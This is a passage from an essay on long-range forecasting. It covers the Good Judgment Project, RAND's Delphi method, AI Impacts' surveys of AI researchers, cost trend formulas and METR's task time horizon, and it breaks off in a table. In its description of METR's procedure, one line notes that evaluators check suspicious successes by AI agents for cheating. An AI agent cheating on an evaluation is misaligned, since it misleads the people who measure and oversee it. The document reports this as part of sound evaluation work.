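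Even when a question is exact, chance can make the better forecasting method score worse. One tournament question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered the figure as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where lower scores are better. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned the same scores.

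**Recruitment.** More than 2,200 people took part in the first year. They had to have a university degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project paid them a small fixed sum regardless of accuracy and published the best scores on leader boards. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the advantage over other research programmes to finding and keeping better forecasters.

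The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, so the comparison shows the effect of training. The most effective version took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from the base rate in comparable cases, average several estimates, extend trends where the data allowed, and watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters had Brier scores about 10% lower, and Kokotajlo gives a range of 6% to 11% across the four years. That is a large improvement for less than an hour of training, although motivation may explain some of it, since trained people also updated their forecasts more often.

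**Teams.** The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, which had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second. Working in teams improved accuracy by roughly 10%, despite the risk that members would copy one another. People who could see the spread of others' forecasts but couldn't talk did better than those who saw nothing and worse than teams, so sharing articles and reasons helped beyond seeing the crowd's opinion. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, helped about as much as teams.

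After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, sixty people, in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. If their scores had been pure luck, only about 2% of them would have reached the top 2% again. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
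|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained individuals | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On the same scale from 0 to 2, superforecasters' scores were 32% to 56% lower than those of trained ordinary teams on questions that stayed open at least a month. Part of that difference came from effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week, before there was much to update.

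The elite teams' own contribution is less clear. The project did not keep a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, so the effects of talent, teammates and the flattering title are hard to separate. Kokotajlo lists traits and habits associated with accuracy among forecasters generally, including intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and frequent updating. These give a fuller picture of the fox, but the evidence is again mostly correlational.

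Forecasters of all kinds were still overconfident when they felt certain. Events they called 100% certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open happened only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for the last fifth. Forecasters had often become certain too early and not revised their forecasts.

### Weighting, averaging and extremising

The project submitted one probability per question each day, so it had to combine thousands of opinions. It took a weighted average, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records and updated often. If one person is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average is right. Even when errors don't fully cancel, the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it.

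The last step, extremising, moves the average away from 50%. A common formula is

P = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast, P is the final one, and a sets the strength. If a is 1, nothing changes. Suppose four people say 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%, so the average is 70%. With a = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than any of the four people because each may know something the others don't. If two people start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that alone justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, someone with both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, which is 84%. Averaging their forecasts gives only 70%, as if the second piece of evidence repeated the first. If they had both read the same article, 70% would be correct and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The right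 value of a therefore depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps.

On the 0 to 1 scale, raising a forecast from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.03 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time.

| Step | Comparison | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
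| Question writing | None, as all teams had the same questions | Unknown |
| Recruitment | Other research programmes | About 10% |
| Training | Random assignment | About 10% |
| Teams or markets | Random assignment, against working alone | About 10% |
| Selecting superforecasters | Trained ordinary teams, not random | 32–56% |
| Averaging | Individuals in Tetlock's first study | Beat 70% of foxes and 95% of hedgehogs |
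| Weighting and extremising | A plain average | About 35% |

The percentages cannot be added together, because some measure improvements in individual forecasts and others in the combined forecast, and because the benefits overlap. In the second year, for example, training helped teams in the middle weeks of a question but not in the first or last. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues also report the gain from weighting and extremising as one figure, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought that extremising had worked in the tournament by a fluke, and that later data were less favourable.

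Over the first two years, the project's best methods were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 25% to 30%. People often retell this as superforecasters beating spies. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters too, but was corrected to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts. The correction matters because a good formula for combining forecasts can beat a market even if the forecasters know less than the traders.

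### From months to decades

The questions that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues scored stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. Most questions in the tournament as a whole resolved within a year. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. In unpublished project data reproduced by Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters were close to chance at about 375 days. Superforecasters did much better at that range, and were roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days.

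That second result doesn't show that superforecasters' accuracy would also fade slowly over decades, because the tournament had no questions about events five or more years away. Tetlock's first study is mildly encouraging, because individuals who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on longer ones. But the longer questions mostly covered three to five years, and even the best humans were less accurate than statistical models.

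Several of the project's methods also depend on quick results. Superforecasters learned from scores that arrived within months, and they improved their forecasts as news came in. Someone who gives a probability for an event in 2050 has to act on it before getting either benefit. The project chose its superforecasters by their records on short-term questions, and selecting people in the same way for skill at thirty-year forecasts would take thirty years.

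The best way to combine forecasts may also depend on how far ahead they look. In the 25-year follow-up, Tetlock and his colleagues tried a method that estimates how much separate information the forecasters have, which is the same problem extremising addresses. With enough forecasts, this method did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters' special knowledge had lost its value by then, so most of the remaining disagreement was noise. If that is right, extremising a crowd's forecast for the distant future could make it more confident than the forecasters' information justifies.

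A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that it is fairly easy to predict that computing hardware or solar panels will keep getting cheaper, but very hard to predict the appearance of a new technology. Using base rates was the part of the training most clearly associated with accuracy, but base rates are less useful for something that has never happened. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a very low chance of winning Olympiad gold, which it later did.

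Tetlock has proposed avoiding the long wait for results by breaking a large question into many small ones that resolve soon and bear on the answer. For example, two people who disagree about whether machines will do most research by 2045 could forecast how many AI-written papers reviewers will accept next year. Their forecasts would be scored soon enough to be useful, but they would still have to judge how much the result bears on the 2045 question, and no short tournament can score that judgment.

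## Surveys and structured questioning of experts

Planners who can't wait decades to see how accurate forecasters were often turn to expert elicitation, which collects experts' judgments by a fixed procedure so that they are easier to compare, combine and eventually score. In a Delphi study, a small panel answers the same questions several times and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In an ordinary survey, hundreds or thousands of experts answer once, without seeing each other's answers.

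### Delphi as RAND built it

RAND began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. The method became widely known through Gordon and Helmer's (1964) *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which covered developments up to fifty years ahead. They argued that governments already relied on intuition to plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, so they might as well gather it systematically. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) wanted to replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with craftsmanlike analysis.

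In a committee, a persuasive speaker can win over the others with a bad argument, and people hesitate to contradict the majority or abandon a view they have stated in public. Delphi avoids these pressures by having experts answer in writing, without knowing who said what. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on breakthroughs worked like this:

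1. Each expert listed inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the replies to 49 items.
2. The experts spread their probability for each item over a series of time periods. From this the organisers estimated the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance, then found the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers.
3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. They asked again about 17 of the others, with some new wording, and anyone whose date fell outside a stated range had to explain why.
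4. For items still in dispute, the experts saw the majority view and the minority's reasons, and gave a final date.

Gordon and Helmer followed two of the disputed items in detail. The table gives the median 50% date, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Round | Chemical control of hereditary defects | Drugs that change personality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
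| 3 | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| 4 | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

### What the rounds add

The panellists disagreed about drugs partly because they disagreed about what the item meant. The organisers first asked only about "personality control drugs". By the last round they asked about widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to change specific personality traits. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers. They were less sure why the median had moved by 67 years, because the panel's membership had also changed.

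*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, proposes judging such studies by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Delphi can reduce the avoidable kind, which comes from ambiguous questions, overlooked arguments and deference to senior colleagues. But a panel can't supply knowledge that none of its members has. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and could only narrow down the dates of developments already foreseen. Just over half of their respondents were RAND staff or consultants, who may also have shared assumptions that more rounds would not expose.

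Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the third round, experts who kept a date outside the stated range had to justify it in writing, while those who moved into the range did not, so some may have moved to avoid the extra work. Anonymity removes the embarrassment of disagreeing with a famous colleague, but experts can still see what the majority predicted.

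News can change people's answers as well. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the chance of another major war. None of the experts who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought events in between had made the panel more hopeful. If so, a single questionnaire in January might have given much the same result as four rounds.

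Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether the rounds improve accuracy. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a large set of such experiments that RAND ran in 1968. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse. But those groups were estimating facts that someone could look up. Feedback can help when one member partly remembers the answer, which is impossible when the question is about the future.

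### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

The panel's date for correcting hereditary defects was very accurate. The question was when this would be feasible, not when it would be routine, and in 2000 French doctors reported that they had used gene therapy to correct an inherited immune deficiency in infants. The minority had expected success later or never because they thought doctors would have to treat the embryo. The French doctors instead altered cells taken from the children's bone marrow. The forecast for drugs that change personality is harder to grade. Prozac went on sale in the United States in 1988, but it is debatable whether an antidepressant changes personality.

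The population panel also did well to expect much slower growth than simply extending the past trend would imply, and to name the acceptance of birth control as the least predictable influence. Growth began to slow within a few years, which von Foerster's formula had not allowed for.

Other panels got even the order of events wrong. In Gordon and Helmer's charts, which list developments by median date, the space panel put a permanent ten-man Moon base and a manned Mars landing ahead of small unmanned probes leaving the solar system. The probes have left, and the other two still haven't happened. The space experts agreed closely about the following 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable the experts expected to keep. Their agreement therefore reflected a plan that governments could later abandon. The automation panel expected a machine to score above 150 on IQ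 tests before people could print newspapers sent electronically to their homes. People were printing news from the web in the 1990s, about three decades before AI systems did well on such tests.

The war panel's final estimates were a 10% chance of war between the great powers within ten years and a 25% chance within 25. These are roughly consistent, since a constant risk of 10% per decade gives 23% over 25 years. No such war followed. But if the 25% estimate was right, there was still a 75% chance of no war, so one period without war barely tests it.

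Some of this study's items can't be graded. One is the central data store with "wide access", which Muehlhauser could date to three different decades because the meaning of "wide" was still unclear after four rounds of questions.

### Surveying AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a far larger group with a single questionnaire. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers collected the names of everyone who published at six leading AI research venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They tested the effect of payment on two random groups of 1,003 people, then offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

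A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no obvious reason to reply more often. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those contacted. Researchers with first degrees from Asia also replied less often, and they expected advanced AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

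The best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The organisers asked a random half how many years it would be until the chance of such machines existing reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

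### From three points to one date

To combine the two kinds of answer, AI Impacts turned each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, for which the chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, the organisers chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The average crosses 50% in 2047, the date that most news reports gave.

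The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found cases where it fitted two of them exactly and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors had little effect on the combined forecast, which was almost the same with curves that pass through every point.

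The choice of average makes more difference. Suppose three researchers' curves put the chance of an event by 2047 at 5%, 45% and 100%. The mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although the middle researcher thinks the event will probably come later. Using the median would avoid this, but it would ignore how certain the third researcher is. Adamczewski chose the median, but with very low confidence that it was an improvement. Averaging the years themselves works badly because a few people name enormous numbers. When the organisers asked about the automation of all occupations, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

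### All tasks or all occupations

That question was about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the combined answers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for all tasks.

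AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers about tasks and a different 774 about occupations, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. Because it assigned researchers to the questions at random, the gap must come almost entirely from the wording. The median answers before any curve fitting show how large the effect is.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 | 70 |
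| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

For a point 20 years away, the typical researcher gave a probability of 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. "Every task" may bring to mind a list of benchmarks that AI systems are already working through, while "every occupation" may suggest a surgeon or a head teacher, including the awkward parts of the job that nobody writes down. We can't tell from the survey whether that is the reason. Nor can we tell from logic alone which date to change. Someone who believes 2116 for occupations should make the date for tasks at least 69 years later, while someone who believes 2047 for tasks should make the date for occupations at least 69 years earlier.

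Answers to questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power were also inconsistent. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause such an outcome, but 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into a single estimate. His calculation for occupations alone differs slightly from the published 2116.

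| Answers used | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined figure is a compromise between two contradictory answers, so it shouldn't be read as researchers' considered view. But it is less misleading than 2047 alone, which Adamczewski found the press reported far more often than the later date. He also recommends showing how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

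A Delphi study might handle this contradiction better, because an organiser could show it to both groups, ask for their reasons and let everyone answer again. AI Impacts' respondents answered once, in about a quarter of an hour, and never saw the curves drawn from their answers.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost unchanged, so any bias caused by the wording should affect each survey in roughly the same way. This makes the surveys better at detecting changes of opinion than at producing a trustworthy date.

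| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for all tasks | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date for all tasks hardly moved in the first six years. (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gave AI Impacts' preliminary results, put the 2022 figure at 2059.) It then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which AI Impacts ran only about fourteen months apart. The date for all occupations came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also gives the 2023 group's 10% dates, which were 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

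OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and researchers who had not expected such a capable system so soon had good reason to revise their dates. The sample could also explain part of the change, because AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. But the dates for most of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier too. It is sensible to revise a forecast after a surprise, but if one year's products could move the date by 13 years, the earlier forecast was very uncertain.

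AI Impacts questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again. The answers are now about two years old.

### Milestones that have come due

The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks can be checked long before 2047. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2026 AI could write a high-school essay that would earn a good grade. Language models were doing that by 2023 at the latest. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by the early 2020s, but no robot could do so by then. In 2023, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download and fine-tune a language model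 by itself. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

These examples suggest that researchers were too cautious about language and software and too optimistic about robots' dexterity, but they don't show how accurate the forecasts were overall. About half of all tasks should be achieved before their 50% dates, so an early achievement is not in itself a forecasting error. A proper test would check every task in a survey and count how many were achieved by their 50% dates.

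AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" makes such a count difficult. A task qualifies once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove the opposite, so a defender of the laundry forecast could always say that no laboratory had tried. The definition usefully separates technical ability from business decisions, but it makes forecasts harder to resolve. Asking when someone will publicly demonstrate each task would make the answers much easier to score.

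### Are AI researchers experts on the future of AI?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, who organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and also like older predictions that had already failed. Twenty years is a convenient distance for a forecaster because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will check the prediction.

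The dates predicted in AI Impacts' surveys have moved earlier. If respondents had simply kept saying "in twenty years", the dates would have moved one year later every year. But the 2023 figure of 24 years is now within Armstrong and Sotala's range, and the median researcher asked directly for a 50% date for all tasks said exactly 20 years. If progress continues and a later survey still puts the date about twenty years away, habit will be the more likely explanation.

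AI researchers know some things that help predict when machines will be able to do everything, such as which methods are improving and where current systems fail. But the date also depends on investment, the supply of chips and discoveries nobody has made yet. Few researchers have ever had a long-range forecast scored. In Tetlock's study, specialists did well at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, where they understood what a country needed to build a bomb. AI researchers don't have a comparable understanding of what human-level AI requires.

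The choice of experts also affects the answer. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their survey came some years before AI Impacts' first, which put the 50% date at 2061, and their sample included attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts avoids the most obvious form of this bias by inviting everyone who published at its chosen venues, but people who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to make a career of it.

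The gap is wider still between an AI laboratory's staff and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff may be better informed because they use the newest systems every day, but they also chose to work there, and their company's success depends on rapid progress. A survey can't separate these influences, though the outcomes in 2030 will show which group was closer.

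Recent short-range results slightly favour the specialists. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its speed, though by less than superforecasters had. But according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel have since given an earlier date than the experts for AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks, so they are not always the more cautious group.

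Grace sees little reason to think the surveys' forecasts are highly reliable and calls them rough estimates. Her defence of them is close to Gordon and Helmer's in 1964. She argues that policymakers already rely on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better still, where one exists.

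## Extending trends: formulas, errors and breaks

Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model to a survey where such a model exists, and such models do exist for the cost of many technologies. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Researchers can test the method without waiting decades by hiding all the data after, say, 1980, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing the forecast with the hidden data.

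### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters mostly use one of two formulas. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost changes by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, e is about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in about seven years. Moore's trend for transistors on a chip and Kurzweil's computing curves have the same exponential form, and many products unrelated to computers also improve exponentially. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate μ at −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar panels and −0.02 for American milk.

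Wright's law is older and replaces time with experience. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, in a paper on the cost of aeroplanes:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production (all the units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls with experience. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, so applying his formula to products whose designs keep changing extends it. Ford's Model T fits the formula quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

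Wright's law and Moore's law give identical forecasts when production grows at a steady rate. If Q grows as e^(gt), then under Wright's law the cost falls as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. With b at 0.32 and g at 0.30, the cost falls at a rate of about 0.10 a year.

Formulas that tie costs to production and formulas that tie costs to time imply different policies. If production itself lowers costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas if costs simply fall with time, it can wait. Data from a steadily growing industry can't show which is right. Lower costs may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

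In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas, including these two, on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available at past dates and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was "not far behind", a summary repeated in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast too high or too low, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly better at the longest ranges, where there were few forecasts to compare. Moore's law is easier to use, because anyone forecasting with Wright's law must also predict how much the industry will have produced by the forecast date.

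### How wrong a trend should expect to be

A line drawn through past costs gives a single figure for 2035, with no sign of how far off it may be. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the error should be. Their method depends on treating costs as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + a random shock

Suppose a shortage raises the price of a component by 10%. An ordinary regression line treats the increase as temporary and predicts that the price will return to the line next year. In a random walk, the increase stays and later changes start from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better, especially at short range. To use it, a forecaster starts from today's cost and adds the average of the last m yearly changes for each future year.

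Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks keep arriving, and if each has variance K², then t years of them have variance K² × t. The average of m past changes is also an imperfect estimate of the true drift, with variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so after t years it is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large. Adding the two gives

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

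The table gives the variance, in units of K², for a trend estimated from ten yearly changes. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Years ahead | From new shocks | From error in the drift | Total variance | Standard error, relative to one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 7.4 |

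At ten years, the standard error is about 4.3 times what it is at one year. Beyond ten years, not knowing the true drift causes more of the error than new shocks do. The same holds for any trend extended further into the future than its data go into the past.

These errors can be large even for a fairly steady trend. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have bigger shocks, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.10 for a cost that falls at 0.10 a year. With ten years of data, the central forecast for such a product's cost ten years ahead is 37% of today's. The 95% range runs from 13% to 101%, so the product has roughly a one in forty chance of being no cheaper. For transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, the central forecast is 0.7% of today's cost and the upper end of the range is about 8%, so the cost is almost certain to fall, though by how much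 is very uncertain.

Farmer and Lafond tested their theory on historical data for 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each fitted to only five yearly changes. Years of fast improvement tended to follow one another, which makes long forecasts somewhat less accurate than the simple formula implies. Once they allowed for this, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as they expected. They also forecast a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Panel prices have fallen a long way since then.

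The 53 technologies were not a random sample, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 for which they could find data and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement. Nuclear and solar power both found their first practical uses in the late 1950s. Nuclear electricity has since become two or three times more expensive, while solar panel prices had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which of the two to leave out, so the error formula is most useful for technologies that have already been getting cheaper for some time.

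### Trends compared with judgment

Jing Meng and colleagues made the most direct comparison between trends and experts in 2021. They took six energy technologies for which experts had earlier given probability ranges for future costs, made forecasts from cost trends as of similar dates, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The trend models came closer, and the actual costs fell inside their ranges more often. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because of policies and market changes across the whole energy sector, according to Meng and colleagues. Because the six technologies were exposed to the same policies, they provide fewer than six independent tests. Experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

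Other studies have graded large collections of old forecasts. Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast range, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of the forecasts for up to ten years passed this test, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The allowance grows with the range, so long forecasts weren't held to a tighter standard. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were the most accurate about timing, while experts were better at predicting which events would eventually happen.

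Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive conclusion. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, giving partial credit to predictions that were partly right. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high".

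Much of the difference from the 14% may come from how the forecasts were graded. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, was selling it, or was using it experimentally by 2020. If someone predicted in 1996 that armed drones would exist by 2020, and they appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the drones came 15 years early and their rule allows about seven. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. That makes the test harder for the forecasters, but it discards any information about how confident they were.

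Their study doesn't compare trends with judgment, since few of the sources used a formal method. But predictions about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects such as firepower, the same divide that Albright and Hines found. One possible reason is that optimists about information technology have a much steeper trend to rely on. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the four kinds of computer and laser hardware improved at rates of 0.36 to 0.58 a year, compared with 0.12 or less for the chemicals.

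Mullins (2018), the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, is less helpful because it graded a predicted level, such as the employment of Canadian women, by the date when the quantity first reached it. When a quantity changes slowly, a small error in the level becomes a large error in the date. For quantities that change very fast, such as the best-known measure of progress in AI, even a large error in the level becomes a small error in the date.

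### METR's task time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
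2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

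If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours, a quarter as long, and a 99% horizon of just under five minutes. An eight-hour headline figure therefore doesn't make it safe to hand over a day's work. The 50% is also an average, and the odds can vary widely between tasks of the same length. Among tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

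The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The fitted period decides the forecast

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Starting the fitted line at a different point in METR's data gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(24/7), or about 11, and a four-month doubling time by 2⁶, or 64.

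METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of tasks. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends that figure for two years at each rate METR reported.

| Data fitted | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
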